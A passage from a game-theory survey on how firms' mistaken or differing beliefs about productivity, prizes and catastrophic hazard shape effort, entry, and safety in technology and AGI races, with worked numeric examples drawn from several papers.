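| Everyone's effort counts twice as much | 0.250, 0.250 | 0.160, 0.040 |

Optimism in the last row has no effect because it doesn't change anyone's share of the total. The parameter B in the model of Jensen and colleagues, the productivity of performance research, can belong to either of the last two rows. A firm that overestimates only its own B by a factor of two has λ = 2. If it overestimates everyone's B by that factor, the error cancels out, provided that performance doesn't affect safety (θ = 0). A modeller who calls a firm "optimistic about performance research" therefore has to say whose research the firm is optimistic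 about.

Optimism about safety productivity, A, mostly works like an inflated prize, because a firm that thinks its technology is safer thinks a win is worth more. Safety spending follows the same kind of rule as effort. In the running example, a firm with a chance of winning q and a believed safety σ buys q·σ(1 − σ)/r units of safety compute. For firm 2, this is 0.532 × 0.903 × 0.097 / 0.2 = 0.233, as before. For a given chance of winning, a firm that becomes more optimistic about A therefore spends less on safety if it thinks a safe outcome is more likely than not, and more if it doesn't.

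A firm with a one-half chance of winning buys 0.58 units of safety compute if it believes A is 1, 0.625 if it believes A is 1.6, and 0.4 if it believes A is 10. But two firms that both believe A is below 1.6 would expect to lose money and would rather leave the race, so the case in which optimism raises safety spending matters only if firms have some other reason to stay.

### When firms differ in confidence

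Suppose firm 2 is overconfident, with λ = 2, and firm 1 is accurate. Firm 2 spends 0.228 and firm 1 spends 0.250. Firm 2 believes it has a 65% chance of winning, but its true chance is 48%. Its true payoff is slightly below 0.25, and firm 1's rises to 0.273. Firm 2's overconfidence therefore helps firm 1, whereas overrating the prize cut firm 1's payoff to 0.111.

Lien and colleagues show that when one of two players misjudges his own effectiveness, both players' efforts are highest if the bias is zero, so underconfidence reduces effort as well as overconfidence. A firm that thinks its effort counts half as much as it does spends 0.208 against an accurate rival, and the rival spends 0.248.

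With a third firm in the race, mild overconfidence has the opposite effect. If one firm has λ = 2 and the other two are accurate, it spends 0.249 and they spend 0.217 each, whereas each firm would spend 0.222 if all three were accurate. The overconfident firm's true payoff rises from 0.111 to 0.116, and each rival's falls to 0.101.

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that among n ≥ 3 equally able firms, some accurate and the rest equally overconfident, the overconfident firms spend more as long as λ is below (n − 1)². With three firms the threshold is 4. If all three spend the same amount, an accurate firm believes its chance of winning, P, is 1/3, and a firm with λ = 4 believes it is 2/3. The product P(1 − P) is 2/9 for both, so they choose the same effort.

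When two firms are both biased, the more confident one may spend more or less than the other. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, find that a player works harder than his rival only if his confidence is in an intermediate range. For example, against a rival with confidence λ = 2, a firm spends more than the rival if its own λ is between 0.5 and 2, and less if it is outside this range.

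A firm can also misjudge its rival's strength. Deng and colleagues model an established employee who competes with a new hire for a promotion and doesn't know how much the new hire values it. Suppose the new hire's value is equally likely to be 1 or 4, but the established employee is sure that it is 1. If his own value is 4, this error lowers his effort from 0.735 to 0.64. If his own value is 1, the error raises his effort from 0.213 to 0.25 because it keeps him from being discouraged. Correcting his overconfidence therefore raises his effort if his own value is above the geometric mean of the new hire's two possible values, which is 2 here, and lowers it if his value is below.

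If both firms are very underconfident, there may be more than one equilibrium. Lien and colleagues give an example in which each of two players thinks his effort counts a quarter as much as it does. In one equilibrium, each player spends 0.16. In another, one player spends 0.233 and the other 0.034, and in a third the roles are reversed. In the two unequal equilibria, the player who spends less thinks it is hardly worth competing, while the player who spends more thinks he is barely doing enough. The uniqueness result of Santos-Pinto and Sekeris doesn't apply here because they assume that at most one player is underconfident.

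Best-response iteration is unstable around all three of these equilibria. A solver that moves each firm halfway to its best response can reach one of the unequal equilibria, but it will reach only the equal one if it starts both firms at the same budget.

### The rule for winning matters too

In a rank-order tournament, each player's output is his effort plus random noise, and the player with the higher output wins. The chance of winning therefore depends on the gap between the efforts, not their ratio. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris show that when players have equal ability and costs, biased beliefs can raise both players' efforts in such a tournament, but never in a two-player contest with the share rule.

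Suppose effort x costs x²/2, the prize is 1, and a firm's chance of winning is a logistic function of the gap between its effort and its rival's. Two firms with accurate beliefs each choose effort 0.25. If each wrongly believes its own effort counts double, each chooses 0.473. Under the share rule, where a firm's chance of winning is its share of total effort, the same mistake lowers effort from 0.5 to 0.471.

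The two rules can give different answers because they imply different gains from extra effort. Under the logistic rule the gain is λP(1 − P), so believing that each unit of effort counts for more raises it directly, as well as changing P. Under the share rule the gain is P(1 − P)/x, and confidence affects it only through P. A modeller with no strong reason to prefer one rule should therefore try both before concluding that overconfidence speeds up or slows down a two-firm race.

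### How misjudgement changes who enters

Suppose now that firms can choose whether to enter, and that a firm that stays out earns 0.04 elsewhere. Firms enter until the payoff they expect from racing, P², falls to 0.04, so P is 0.2. Firms with accurate beliefs have this chance of winning when five of them compete, and each spends 0.16.

If every potential entrant is overconfident, with λ = 2, the believed chance of winning is 2/(2 + n − 1), which equals 0.2 when n is 9. Nine firms enter, and since P is still 0.2, each still spends 0.16. Total spending rises from 0.8 to 1.44 only because more firms enter. Each firm's true chance of winning is 1/9, so its true payoff is −0.049, when it could have earned 0.04 by staying out.

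Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that overconfidence always increases the number of entrants, even when it makes the firms in the race spend more, which by itself would discourage entry. *Overconfidence, underconfidence, and entry in contests* (Bansah, Neilson and Lee, 2024) also finds that overconfidence draws players into a contest and underconfidence keeps them out, in a model where players misjudge their probability of success directly. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris object that this approach can produce impossible probabilities for some sizes of bias, such as 120% when a player doubles a 60% chance.

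Overconfident firms can also keep accurate ones out. A newcomer's first unit of effort gains it roughly the prize divided by what the others are already spending. Five firms with λ = 2 spend 1.11, so that unit gains 0.9, which is less than it costs, and an accurate firm stays out. Four such firms spend 0.96, and an accurate firm would enter with a small effort. Five firms with λ = 12 are so sure of winning that they spend only 0.94 in total, so accurate firms would enter again. An observer who sees only the firms in a race might therefore have a biased sample, in which every firm is overconfident because the accurate ones stayed out.

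Overconfidence may also come with lower ability. In another version of the model by Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, some players have low ability but believe they are as good as the best, and at least two players have high ability and know it. The low-ability players spend less and win less often than the high-ability ones, but more than they would if they knew their own ability.

Suppose two firms have full ability, and a third firm's effort counts half as much as theirs. If the third firm knew this, it would spend nothing, and the other two would spend 0.25 each. If it thinks its effort counts as much as theirs, it spends 0.212 and they spend 0.242 each. It then wins 18% of the time, and its true payoff is −0.032. Its mistake also lowers the other two firms' payoffs from 0.25 to 0.168 each.

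### Beliefs that change the technology but not the output

A firm that makes more than one choice may respond to a belief by changing only one of them. Nutz and Stebegg (2022), in *Climate Change Adaptation under Heterogeneous Beliefs*, model firms, such as electricity producers, that agree to disagree about how much warming a tonne of carbon causes. Each firm chooses how much to produce and how clean its technology should be. A carbon tax rises with the temperature, so a firm that expects more warming also expects a higher tax. All the firms sell the same product at a price that falls as total output rises, and there is no winner.

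Suppose two firms face a price of 10 minus total output. A unit of output costs 6 to produce with dirty technology, which emits one unit of carbon, and 7 with clean technology, which emits none. A firm expects to pay β times the total carbon for each unit of carbon it emits, where β depends on its belief about warming. If a firm produces q, of which k is dirty, and total output is Q and total carbon is K, its expected profit is

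(10 − Q)q − 7q + k − βKk

The first two terms depend on how much the firms produce, and the last two on how much carbon they emit. The firm can therefore choose q without thinking about β, as long as k is between zero and q.

If both firms believe β is 1, each produces 1 unit, a third of it with dirty technology. If firm 2 becomes more sceptical about warming and believes β is 2/3, it makes two thirds of its output with dirty technology, and firm 1 reduces its dirty share to one sixth because it expects firm 2's emissions to raise the tax. Total carbon rises from 0.67 to 0.83, but each firm still produces 1 unit.

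In the running example of the AI race, firm 2's optimism also changed its safety spending much more than its performance spending, although the two choices are linked there.

A stronger disagreement does change output. If firm 2 believes β is 0.25, it wants to emit more carbon than 1 unit of dirty production would emit, so it uses only dirty technology and raises its output to 1.25. Firm 1 uses only clean technology and cuts its output to 0.875. Nutz and Stebegg show that once some firm uses only dirty technology, other firms' beliefs can affect total output in unexpected ways. If firm 2 still believes β is 0.25 but firm 1 believes it is 0.5, firm 1 uses a mixture of technologies. If firm 1 then becomes more worried and raises its estimate to 0.625, it emits less, which lowers the tax that firm 2 expects. Firm 2 then produces more, and total output rises slightly, from 2.100 to 2.113, although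 total carbon falls from 1.60 to 1.41.

Two firms with the same average estimate of the warming caused by a unit of carbon can also choose different technologies in this model if one is less sure of its estimate. The expected tax depends on the square of the warming per unit, because the warming per unit determines both how hot the world gets and how much each extra unit adds. A firm that thinks the warming per unit is equally likely to be 1 or 3 therefore acts as if it were certain that it is about 2.24, rather than the average of 2.

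## Modelling disagreement about a shared catastrophe

In the running example, the only harm from a disaster is that the winner loses its prize (d = 0). Some technologies could instead ruin every firm in the race, including the losers. Each firm then has to judge the danger of its rivals' products as well as its own. A firm that thinks the danger is high would like everyone to slow down, but whether it does so itself depends on how much that would reduce the risk.

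### When the loosest firm sets the risk

Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they and their colleagues disagreed on the odds. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) collects their recollections. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would go ahead only if the chance was below about three in a million. Hans Bethe was convinced that there was no danger, and Enrico Fermi joked that the chance was about ten percent.

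In Polborn's model, each player chooses how loosely to restrain its own version of a technology. A looser version is stronger in the competition that follows. But there is a critical level of looseness, which nobody knows in advance, and if any player reaches it, disaster strikes them all. The risk therefore depends only on the loosest choice. Write xᵢ for player i's choice, F for the probability that the loosest choice causes a disaster, and vᵢ for the value that player i puts on winning. A disaster costs each player 1. Player i expects

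uᵢ = (1 − F)·qᵢ·vᵢ − F

where qᵢ, the chance of winning if there is no disaster, is the player's share of the total after raising each x to a power μ.

A player who is more careful than a rival can relax to the rival's level without adding any risk, and doing so raises its chance of winning. So in every pure-strategy equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restraint. Polborn proves that this holds even if players value winning differently, and that the set of equilibrium levels depends only on the most reckless player's valuation.

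For example, suppose two firms value the prize at 1, μ is 4, and the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−hx), where x is the looser of the two choices and h is the hazard. Firm i's payoff simplifies to e^(−hx)·(1 + qᵢ) − 1. If the firms are tied and one of them loosens its restraint by 1%, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, which raises 1 + q by 0.67%. The chance of avoiding disaster falls by about hx percent. The firm gains from the change if hx is below 2/3, so the safest equilibrium is

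x = 2/(3h)

Larger deviations don't raise a firm's expected payoff either. At h = 1, each firm chooses 0.667 and expects a payoff of −0.23. A firm that deviated to 1 would expect −0.32.

The risk of disaster in this equilibrium is 1 − e^(−2/3), or 49%. Both firms would much prefer to stay at 0.1, where each would have an expected payoff of 0.36. But then either could double its level to 0.2, win 94% of the time and raise its expected payoff to 0.59.

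The risk is 49% whatever the hazard, as long as both firms know the hazard, because they restrain the technology in proportion to how dangerous it is. Polborn finds the same result in an example where risk rises in proportion to x.

### One optimistic firm is enough

Polborn varies how much the players value winning, but not what they believe about the danger. To extend the model, suppose the true hazard is 1, firm 1 knows this, and firm 2 believes it is 0.5. Each firm knows what the other believes.

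Polborn's reason for equal choices still applies, because a firm below its rival's level can catch up without adding risk, whatever it thinks the hazard is. Firm 1 would move above any common level below 0.667, and firm 2 would move above any common level below 2/(3 × 0.5), or 1.333. In the safest equilibrium, both firms therefore choose 1.333, and the true risk is 1 − e^(−4/3), or 74%.

Firm 1 knows this and still matches firm 2 at 1.333, where its expected payoff is −0.60. If it alone went back to 0.667, its expected payoff would fall to −0.72, because firm 2's choice would keep the risk at 74% and firm 1 would win only one time in 17. If it gave up altogether, its expected payoff would be −0.74.

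| Firm 1's believed h | Firm 2's believed h | Level both choose | Risk as firm 2 sees it | True risk | True payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 49% | 49% | −0.23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 49% | 49% | −0.23 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.333 | 49% | 74% | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.333 | 49% | 74% | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.667 | 49% | 93% | −0.90 |

One optimistic firm makes the race as dangerous as two do, whereas in the running example safety was lower when both firms were optimistic than when only one was. A firm that overestimates the danger makes the race no safer. The optimistic firm here also notices nothing unusual, because it always thinks the race carries the ordinary 49% risk.

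A mistaken belief can do more harm than a strong desire to win. With accurate beliefs and a prize worth v, a firm's lowest acceptable level is 2v/(2 + v). A firm that believes the hazard is half its true value acts like one that knows the hazard but values the prize at four times the cost of a disaster (v = 4). However large v is, the level stays below 2, where the risk is 86%. A firm that believes the hazard is less than a third of its true value goes above 2.

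If the firms value the prize equally, the most optimistic one sets the pace. More generally, the pace-setter is the firm whose lowest acceptable level is highest, and that level depends on both its valuation of the prize and its belief about the hazard. If firm 2 values the prize at only 0.2 but believes the hazard is 0.25, its lowest acceptable level is 0.73, so it still sets the pace for a rival that values the prize at 1 and has an accurate belief about the hazard.

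### How far to trust the result

Every common level above the safest equilibrium, up to the loosest the technology allows, is also an equilibrium, because no firm can lower the risk by tightening its restraint alone. Polborn follows Jack Hirshleifer's argument that players will naturally settle on the best equilibrium. The two firms would at least agree that this is 1.333, since each prefers it to anything looser by its own beliefs. But if they had settled at 2, correcting firm 2's belief would make a lower level possible without moving them from 2.

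Timing matters even more. Firm 1 follows because it takes firm 2's level as given. If firm 1 could instead publicly commit to 0.1 before firm 2 chose, firm 2 would need only about 0.21 to win 95% of the time, and would stop there because going further would add risk for almost no gain. The true risk would be 19%, and firm 1 would expect −0.14 instead of −0.60. Polborn suggests that if players moved in turn, only the best of the simultaneous equilibria would remain, but in this example the first mover does better by holding back much further. This is also true if both firms know that the hazard is 1.

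Polborn shows that if the most eager player values the prize at no more than the cost of a disaster, additional players make the safest equilibrium less reckless, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with more players. But the formula behind this result accounts only for small changes in a player's level. With ten firms in our example, it gives a level of 0.327 and a risk of 28%. Each firm's expected payoff is then −0.21, and a firm could raise its own to −0.16 by jumping to 0.52. Accounting for every possible jump gives a level of 0.427 and a risk of 35%. This is still lower than the 49% risk with two firms, but the reduction is smaller than the formula implies.

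A larger group of firms is also more likely to include an optimist. Suppose each firm has an independent one in ten chance of believing the hazard is half its true value. Among ten firms, at least one is an optimist 65% of the time, and the risk is then 57%. The average risk is about 50% for ten firms, compared with 53% for two, so most of the benefit of having more firms disappears.

The careful firm has less incentive to move faster if doing so costs money. Polborn considers a version where x is a costly investment, and players who value winning much less than the others may then lag. A pessimist would have the same reason to lag, because it doubts that it will survive to enjoy the prize. At the common level of 1.333, firm 1 thinks an extra unit of looseness is worth about 0.20, so it would hold back if a unit cost more than that.

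### A loss that drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks when a player will deploy a dangerous system rather than how loosely it will build one. Two rivals are close to having artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people do. The first to deploy it pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system isn't safe, both players lose D. In the strict winner-takes-all case the follower never gets anything, so the payoffs are

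leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The player prefers to lead when V exceeds I/π. With I = 10 and π = 0.75, that threshold is about 13.3 for any value of D.

At that point, the leader expects a loss. With D = 100, the leader breaks even only when V reaches (10 + 25)/0.75 = 46.7. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy although they expect to lose by it. Doubling D raises the break-even point to 80 and leaves the other threshold at 13.3, so the region widens. In Proposition 3, Tan mistakenly subtracts the higher threshold from the lower one, which gives a difference that falls as D rises, but the conclusion that the region widens is correct.

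If the players disagree only about how bad a disaster would be (D), neither threshold changes, because each player's own D appears in both of the payoffs it compares and cancels out. Disagreement about how safe the technology is for everyone (π) has only a small effect. A player who thinks π is 0.9 has a threshold of 11.1 instead of 13.3.

### When each firm thinks itself the safer one

The loss no longer cancels if a player thinks that its own system is safer than its rival's. Letting the rival deploy then looks more dangerous than deploying, and the gain from leading includes an extra term,

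D(πself − πrival)

which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The threshold becomes

V = (I − D(πself − πrival))/πself

Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Suppose the true safety of both systems is 0.75, but each firm believes its own is 0.80. With D = 100, the threshold falls from 13.3 to 5/0.8 = 6.25. Expecting to collect the prize more often would, on its own, lower the threshold only to 12.5. A larger D lowers the threshold further. At D = 200 it is zero, and each firm would deploy a worthless system just to stop the other from deploying first.

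The two firms can't both be right that they are the safer one. At the true values, a firm that deploys at 6.25 has an expected payoff of −30.3, compared with −25 as the follower. The true safety would probably also be below 0.75, because safety in Tan's model improves with research time, which earlier deployment shortens.

Tan stops at each firm's own threshold, but firms that know each other's beliefs would look further. Below the break-even point, a firm expects to lose by deploying, so it would rather wait for as long as its rival is sure to wait too. It needs to move only just before its rival would. The date of deployment therefore depends on the higher of the two thresholds. (D is 100 in each row.)

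| What the firms believe | Firm 1's threshold | Firm 2's threshold | Prize at which someone deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems are 0.75 safe | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Firm 1 thinks its own is 0.80, firm 2 thinks both are 0.75 | 6.25 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Each thinks its own is 0.80 and the other's 0.75 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Both think firm 1's is 0.80 and firm 2's is 0.75 | 6.25 | 20 | 20 |

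Overconfidence speeds up deployment only if both firms are overconfident, whereas in Polborn's game one overconfident firm is enough. If the firms agree about which of them is safer, deployment comes later than it would if they were equally safe, because the less safe firm is willing to let the other lead.

The outcome also depends on what the firms know about each other's beliefs. If each thinks it is the safer one and wrongly assumes that its rival agrees, each expects the other to hold off until the prize is worth 20, so both wait until then. Once they learn that they disagree, they deploy when the prize is worth 6.25.

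### When the cancellation fails

Tan's result requires both players to lose the same amount. If the deploying firm would lose D but a follower, perhaps because it is far away, would lose only 60% of that, the threshold rises from 13.3 to 26.7 when D = 100 and to 40 when D = 200. A worse disaster therefore delays deployment in this case. Tan acknowledges that exposure may differ in practice and leaves that case to later work.

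The result also depends on comparing leading only with following, which leaves out the case where neither firm deploys and neither loses anything. Tan omits this case on the grounds that the race is already under way and each firm takes the other's acceleration for granted. The omission is reasonable if the prize will keep growing until one firm would want to deploy regardless of the other. Each firm then tries to deploy just before the other, and the deployment date moves earlier until it reaches the threshold in the table.

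But if the prize stops growing at 40, a firm with accurate beliefs expects 30 − 25 − 10 = −5 from deploying, so it waits if it trusts its rival to wait. Both firms waiting forever is therefore an equilibrium, even though 40 is well inside the suicide region. A larger D makes this equilibrium easier to sustain because it raises the break-even point.

A single overconfident firm can destroy this equilibrium. If firm 2 thinks its own system has a 0.80 probability of being safe, its break-even point is (10 + 20)/0.8 = 37.5, and at 40 it expects a profit of 2 from deploying. Firm 1 knows this and would rather lead than follow, so it would deploy earlier, and firm 2 would try to deploy before firm 1. They end up deploying at 13.3, whereas neither would have deployed without firm 2's error of five percentage points.

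### Models in which a larger loss restrains the players

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes the option of mutual restraint from the start, as two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. Countries at the same pace are equally likely to win, but a baseline country facing an accelerated one wins only with probability x, below one half. If either accelerates, both incur a shared cost c.

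If a country accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline pace, it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate although both would be better off at the baseline pace. If c is larger, the game is a coordination game, in which both may stay at the baseline pace or both may accelerate. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so both countries may stay at the baseline pace if c is 3, but both accelerate if c is 1.

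Abraham and her co-authors assume that the countries share one assessment of c and leave differing perceptions to future work. In a simple extension of their model, the true c is 3 but country 2 believes it is 1. Country 2 then accelerates whatever country 1 does. Country 1 incurs c whether or not it accelerates, as in Tan's model, so it accelerates too. The less worried player therefore determines the outcome for both, as in Polborn's game, and each country's true payoff is 3 when it could have been 6.

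Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also concludes that adding cumulative existential risk to a race game could create conditions for cooperation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* differs on who can cause the disaster. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or pauses to make it safe. A disaster can happen only if a racing state wins. It then has a 15% chance and costs both states C. A state that pauses while its rival races is less likely to win but still can, so pausing makes a disaster a little less likely, and C doesn't cancel when the state compares pausing with racing.

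By the paper's formulas, if two equally capable states compete for a winner-takes-all prize worth 1 and the paper's uncertainty parameter is 0.1, each state will pause

- if its rival pauses and C is above 1.6
- even if its rival races, if C is above 8.9.

Suppose state 2 believes C is 1, so it races. State 1 races too if it believes C is 5. If it believes C is 10, it pauses alone, wins only 18% of the time, and lowers the chance of disaster from 15% to about 12%. So a careful player can pause while an optimistic one races if pausing alone reduces the risk, but the careful player has to believe C is very high. The paper conjectures that differing beliefs about C will affect whether a moratorium is rational, and leaves the analysis to later work.

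Firms that can watch and respond to each other have more ways to hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the hazard begins when the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold that rises at a steady speed. Suppose that a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's, that safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, and that the hazard is constant beyond the threshold. The paper compares always racing with keeping pace with safety. If the hazard is below 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium. If it is between 0.5 and 1, both are, and if it is above 1, only keeping pace is.

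In that model, too, one optimistic firm can prevent lasting restraint. If the true hazard is 1.2 and firm 1 believes this, but firm 2 believes it is 0.4, firm 2 expects a higher payoff from racing forever than from pacing forever, whatever firm 1 does.

A careful firm has more influence if its rival is only moderately optimistic. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies two firms that keep developing until they choose to stop for good. As in Polborn's game, the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's level. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, they never go beyond the point at which the hazard outweighs the growth in profit a firm could get by continuing alone. If they find out late, they may race for ever, because a firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out.

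In one of their examples, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 with its own technology and shrinks at 0.25 with its rival's, the discount rate is 0.1, and the hazard is 1 while either firm continues. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. By the same formula, if both firms believed the hazard was 0.6, an average delay of more than 7 would be enough.

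Suppose the average delay is 10, firm 1 believes the hazard is 1, and firm 2 believes it is 0.6. Firm 2 would never stop first. Firm 1 would stop first if it trusts firm 2 to stop too, because it then expects 1.38 times its current profit flow from stopping and 1.18 times from racing for ever. Firm 2 also thinks the hazard outweighs the growth in profit, so it stops when it finds out that firm 1 has stopped. The more worried firm therefore ends the race. But if firm 2 believed the hazard was below 0.5, it would carry on alone, and firm 1, knowing this, would do better to keep racing.

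## Letting firms learn from results and from each other

In every race described so far, the firms keep the beliefs they start with. But a real race can last for years, and firms have reasons to revise their beliefs when experiments fail or rivals change course. They can learn about both the technology and the kind of rival they face. Some disagreements fade as evidence builds up, while others persist no matter how long the race lasts. More information can even make a race more dangerous.

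### Losing faith in a project

Sometimes nobody knows whether an invention is possible. If it is, a firm working on it might succeed on any day, so each day without success is a reason to doubt that it is possible. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* adds this doubt to a model like Reinganum's. Each firm chooses a research intensity u, which costs u²/2 per unit of time. In the simplest case, a firm succeeds at rate u if the invention is possible and never succeeds if it isn't.

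In equilibrium, a firm's intensity is what it would choose if it knew the invention was possible, multiplied by its current estimate of the probability that it is. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. Firms certain that the invention is possible would start at an intensity of 2(n − 1)/(2n − 1), where n is the number of firms. This is 0.667 with two firms and 0.889 with five. They would then raise it steadily, because they discount later costs. If all the firms initially put the probability at 50%, they start at half these levels.

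| Time without success | Belief, two firms | Intensity of each, two firms | Belief, five firms | Intensity of each, five firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.333 | 50% | 0.444 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.262 | 19% | 0.188 |
| Long run | towards 0% | 0.050 | towards 0% | 0.020 |

At first, each firm works harder in a race of five than in a race of two, as in Lee and Wilde's model. But five firms produce more evidence of failure in the same time, so they become pessimistic sooner, and by time 1 each is working less hard than a firm in a race of two. In the long run, each firm's intensity settles at the discount rate divided by the number of firms.

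Hussain compares this pattern to research on cold fusion, which surged after two scientists in Utah announced a success in 1989, fell when most other laboratories couldn't repeat it, and continued at a low level. If anyone can enter such a race for free, it lasts only an instant, because so many firms start at once that if none of them succeeds immediately, they all conclude that the invention is impossible.

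These firms all start with the same belief. If they start with different beliefs, those beliefs converge slowly while neither firm succeeds. Suppose firm 1 thinks there is a 50% chance that the invention is possible and firm 2 thinks there is an 80% chance, so their odds are 1 to 1 and 4 to 1. If they fail after doing enough research to have had a 75% chance of success with a possible invention, each firm divides its odds by four. Firm 1 now believes 20% and firm 2 believes 50%, so they are still 30 points apart. The gap closes only when one of them succeeds or when both think the invention is almost certainly impossible.

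### Learning from a rival's exit

Firms can also learn from what their rivals do, if they think their rivals have useful information. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) studies a race between an established firm and a startup that differ only in the quality of their information. The startup can win more often, even though it knows less.

Suppose both firms know the invention has a 50% chance of being possible, and each then runs a private test. The established firm's test is right 80% of the time and the startup's is right two thirds of the time. If the invention is possible, a firm that is still working succeeds at a rate of 1 per unit of time. Working costs a fixed amount per unit of time, which, given the prize, is worth paying only while a firm thinks the chance that the invention is possible is above 10%. A firm that quits can't return, and its rival sees it leave.

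The race then goes as follows.

1. If the established firm's test is bad, it starts out at 20%. With two firms failing, its belief drops to 10% at time 0.41, and it quits.
2. The startup is still working at time 0.41 whatever its own test showed, because a startup with a bad test still believes 18%. It therefore sees whether the established firm leaves, and so learns the result of the better test.
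3. If the established firm leaves, a startup with a bad test leaves at once. A startup with a good test now believes 18%, so it carries on alone until time 1.10.
4. If the established firm stays, its test must have been good. A startup with a bad test then continues until time 1.45, and the established firm leaves with it. If both tests were good, both firms continue until time 2.14.

An established firm with a bad test would gain nothing by waiting to learn from whether the startup quits at time 1.45, because it would want to stop at time 0.75 even if it knew that the startup's test was good. So it leaves early and misses the cases in which the startup goes on to succeed alone. Overall, the established firm wins 22.2% of the time and the startup 23.7%.

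Awaya and Krishna prove that this is the only equilibrium outcome if the established firm's information is much better than the startup's. If the two are almost equally well informed, there can also be an equilibrium with the roles reversed. They also confirm that learning from exits causes the result, since the better-informed firm earns more when firms can't see each other quit. Although the startup's payoff is higher, the established firm wouldn't gain by making its own information worse, because its payoff rises with the quality of its test.

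In this model, a startup that keeps going after an experienced firm has given up has already taken its rival's exit into account, so it isn't overconfident, though it may look that way to an outsider. A startup that truly disagreed, for example by thinking the established firm's test was worthless, would stay longer. With a good test of its own, it would still believe 47% at time 0.41 and would carry on alone until time 2.48 instead of 1.10. With a bad test, it would continue until 1.10 instead of leaving at once. A modeller can therefore tell which case applies from how a firm's plans change when a well-informed rival quits.

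### Mistakes that the results never contradict

A mistaken belief can last if it is wrong only about the results of choices that no firm makes, as in the self-confirming equilibria described earlier. *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2022) gives an example with two firms that make the same product at no cost. The average price is 2 minus total output, but the firms think it might be 4 minus three times total output. After each round, they update their shared belief based on output and price, then adjust how much they produce.

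Suppose they come to think that both formulas are equally likely. They then expect an average price of 3 minus twice total output, and each firm's best response to the other is to produce 0.5. At the resulting total output of 1, both formulas predict an average price of 1. The firms therefore see the prices they expect and have no reason to change their belief or their output, although they still give the wrong formula a probability of one half. If they knew the correct formula, each would produce 0.667 and the price would be 0.667.

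A small experiment would reveal the mistake. If one firm raised its output to 0.6, the average price would be 0.9, but the wrong formula predicts 0.7. After enough rounds, the firms could detect the difference even if prices were noisy. Wu and colleagues show that small random variations in output are enough to find the true equilibrium if every firm's payoff curves downward as its own output rises. Otherwise, the firms may have to try outputs far from their usual ones.

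But the firms may not want to learn the truth. At the mistaken resting point, each earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If both learned the truth, each would earn only 0.667 × 0.667 = 0.444. A firm that learned it alone could produce 0.75 and earn 0.5625, but its rival would see the new price and learn the truth too. In a dangerous race, firms have another reason to avoid experiments, because the one that would settle an argument about safety could cause the disaster.

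Disasters that end the race also distort what firms learn. In the running example, firm 2's technology is safe with probability 70% if A is 10 and 90% if A is 40. Suppose an observer who considers the two values equally likely sees firm 2 win five times without a disaster, with the same budgets each time. That record is about 3.6 times as likely if A is 40 as if A is 10, so the observer's probability that A is 40 rises from 50% to 78%. If A is 10, five wins are all safe only 17% of the time. But if a disaster would end the industry, any observers still there after five wins will have seen five safe ones, whatever the true A.

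A firm can also draw the wrong lesson from results because it is wrong about what its rival believes. In the prize contest, suppose the prize is worth 1 and firm 1 knows this, but firm 2 thinks it is worth 2. Firm 1 sees only who wins, not firm 2's effort, and assumes that firm 2 values the prize correctly. Firm 1 loses two times in three, so it wrongly concludes that each unit of firm 2's effort counts for twice as much as its own.

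If firm 2's research methods were as good as firm 1 believes, both firms would spend 2/9 and firm 1 would win one time in three. Firm 1 does spend 2/9 and win one time in three, so it never finds out that firm 2 actually spends 4/9. The mistake doesn't affect the contest, because firm 1's best response depends only on the strength of the competition, which it judges correctly. But the mistake would be costly if firm 1 paid a high price for firm 2's methods.

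### Doubts about whether a rival will stop

A firm in a race that could end in disaster may know all about the technology and still be unsure what its rival will do. Fudenberg and Koh treat this uncertainty as a question of trust. As in the previous section, two firms develop a technology until they choose to stop for good, and the hazard depends on the more advanced firm.

They begin with firms that trust each other completely and see at once when the other stops, which limits how far either will go. Suppose that when the firms are level, extra technology raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8 if its rival stands still. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 as the technology advances, so it reaches 0.8 at a technology level of 3.47. If one firm stops there, the other will stop too, because beyond that level the hazard exceeds the growth rate of its profit. Each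 firm knows this and prefers stopping together to racing on, so no equilibrium goes beyond 3.47.

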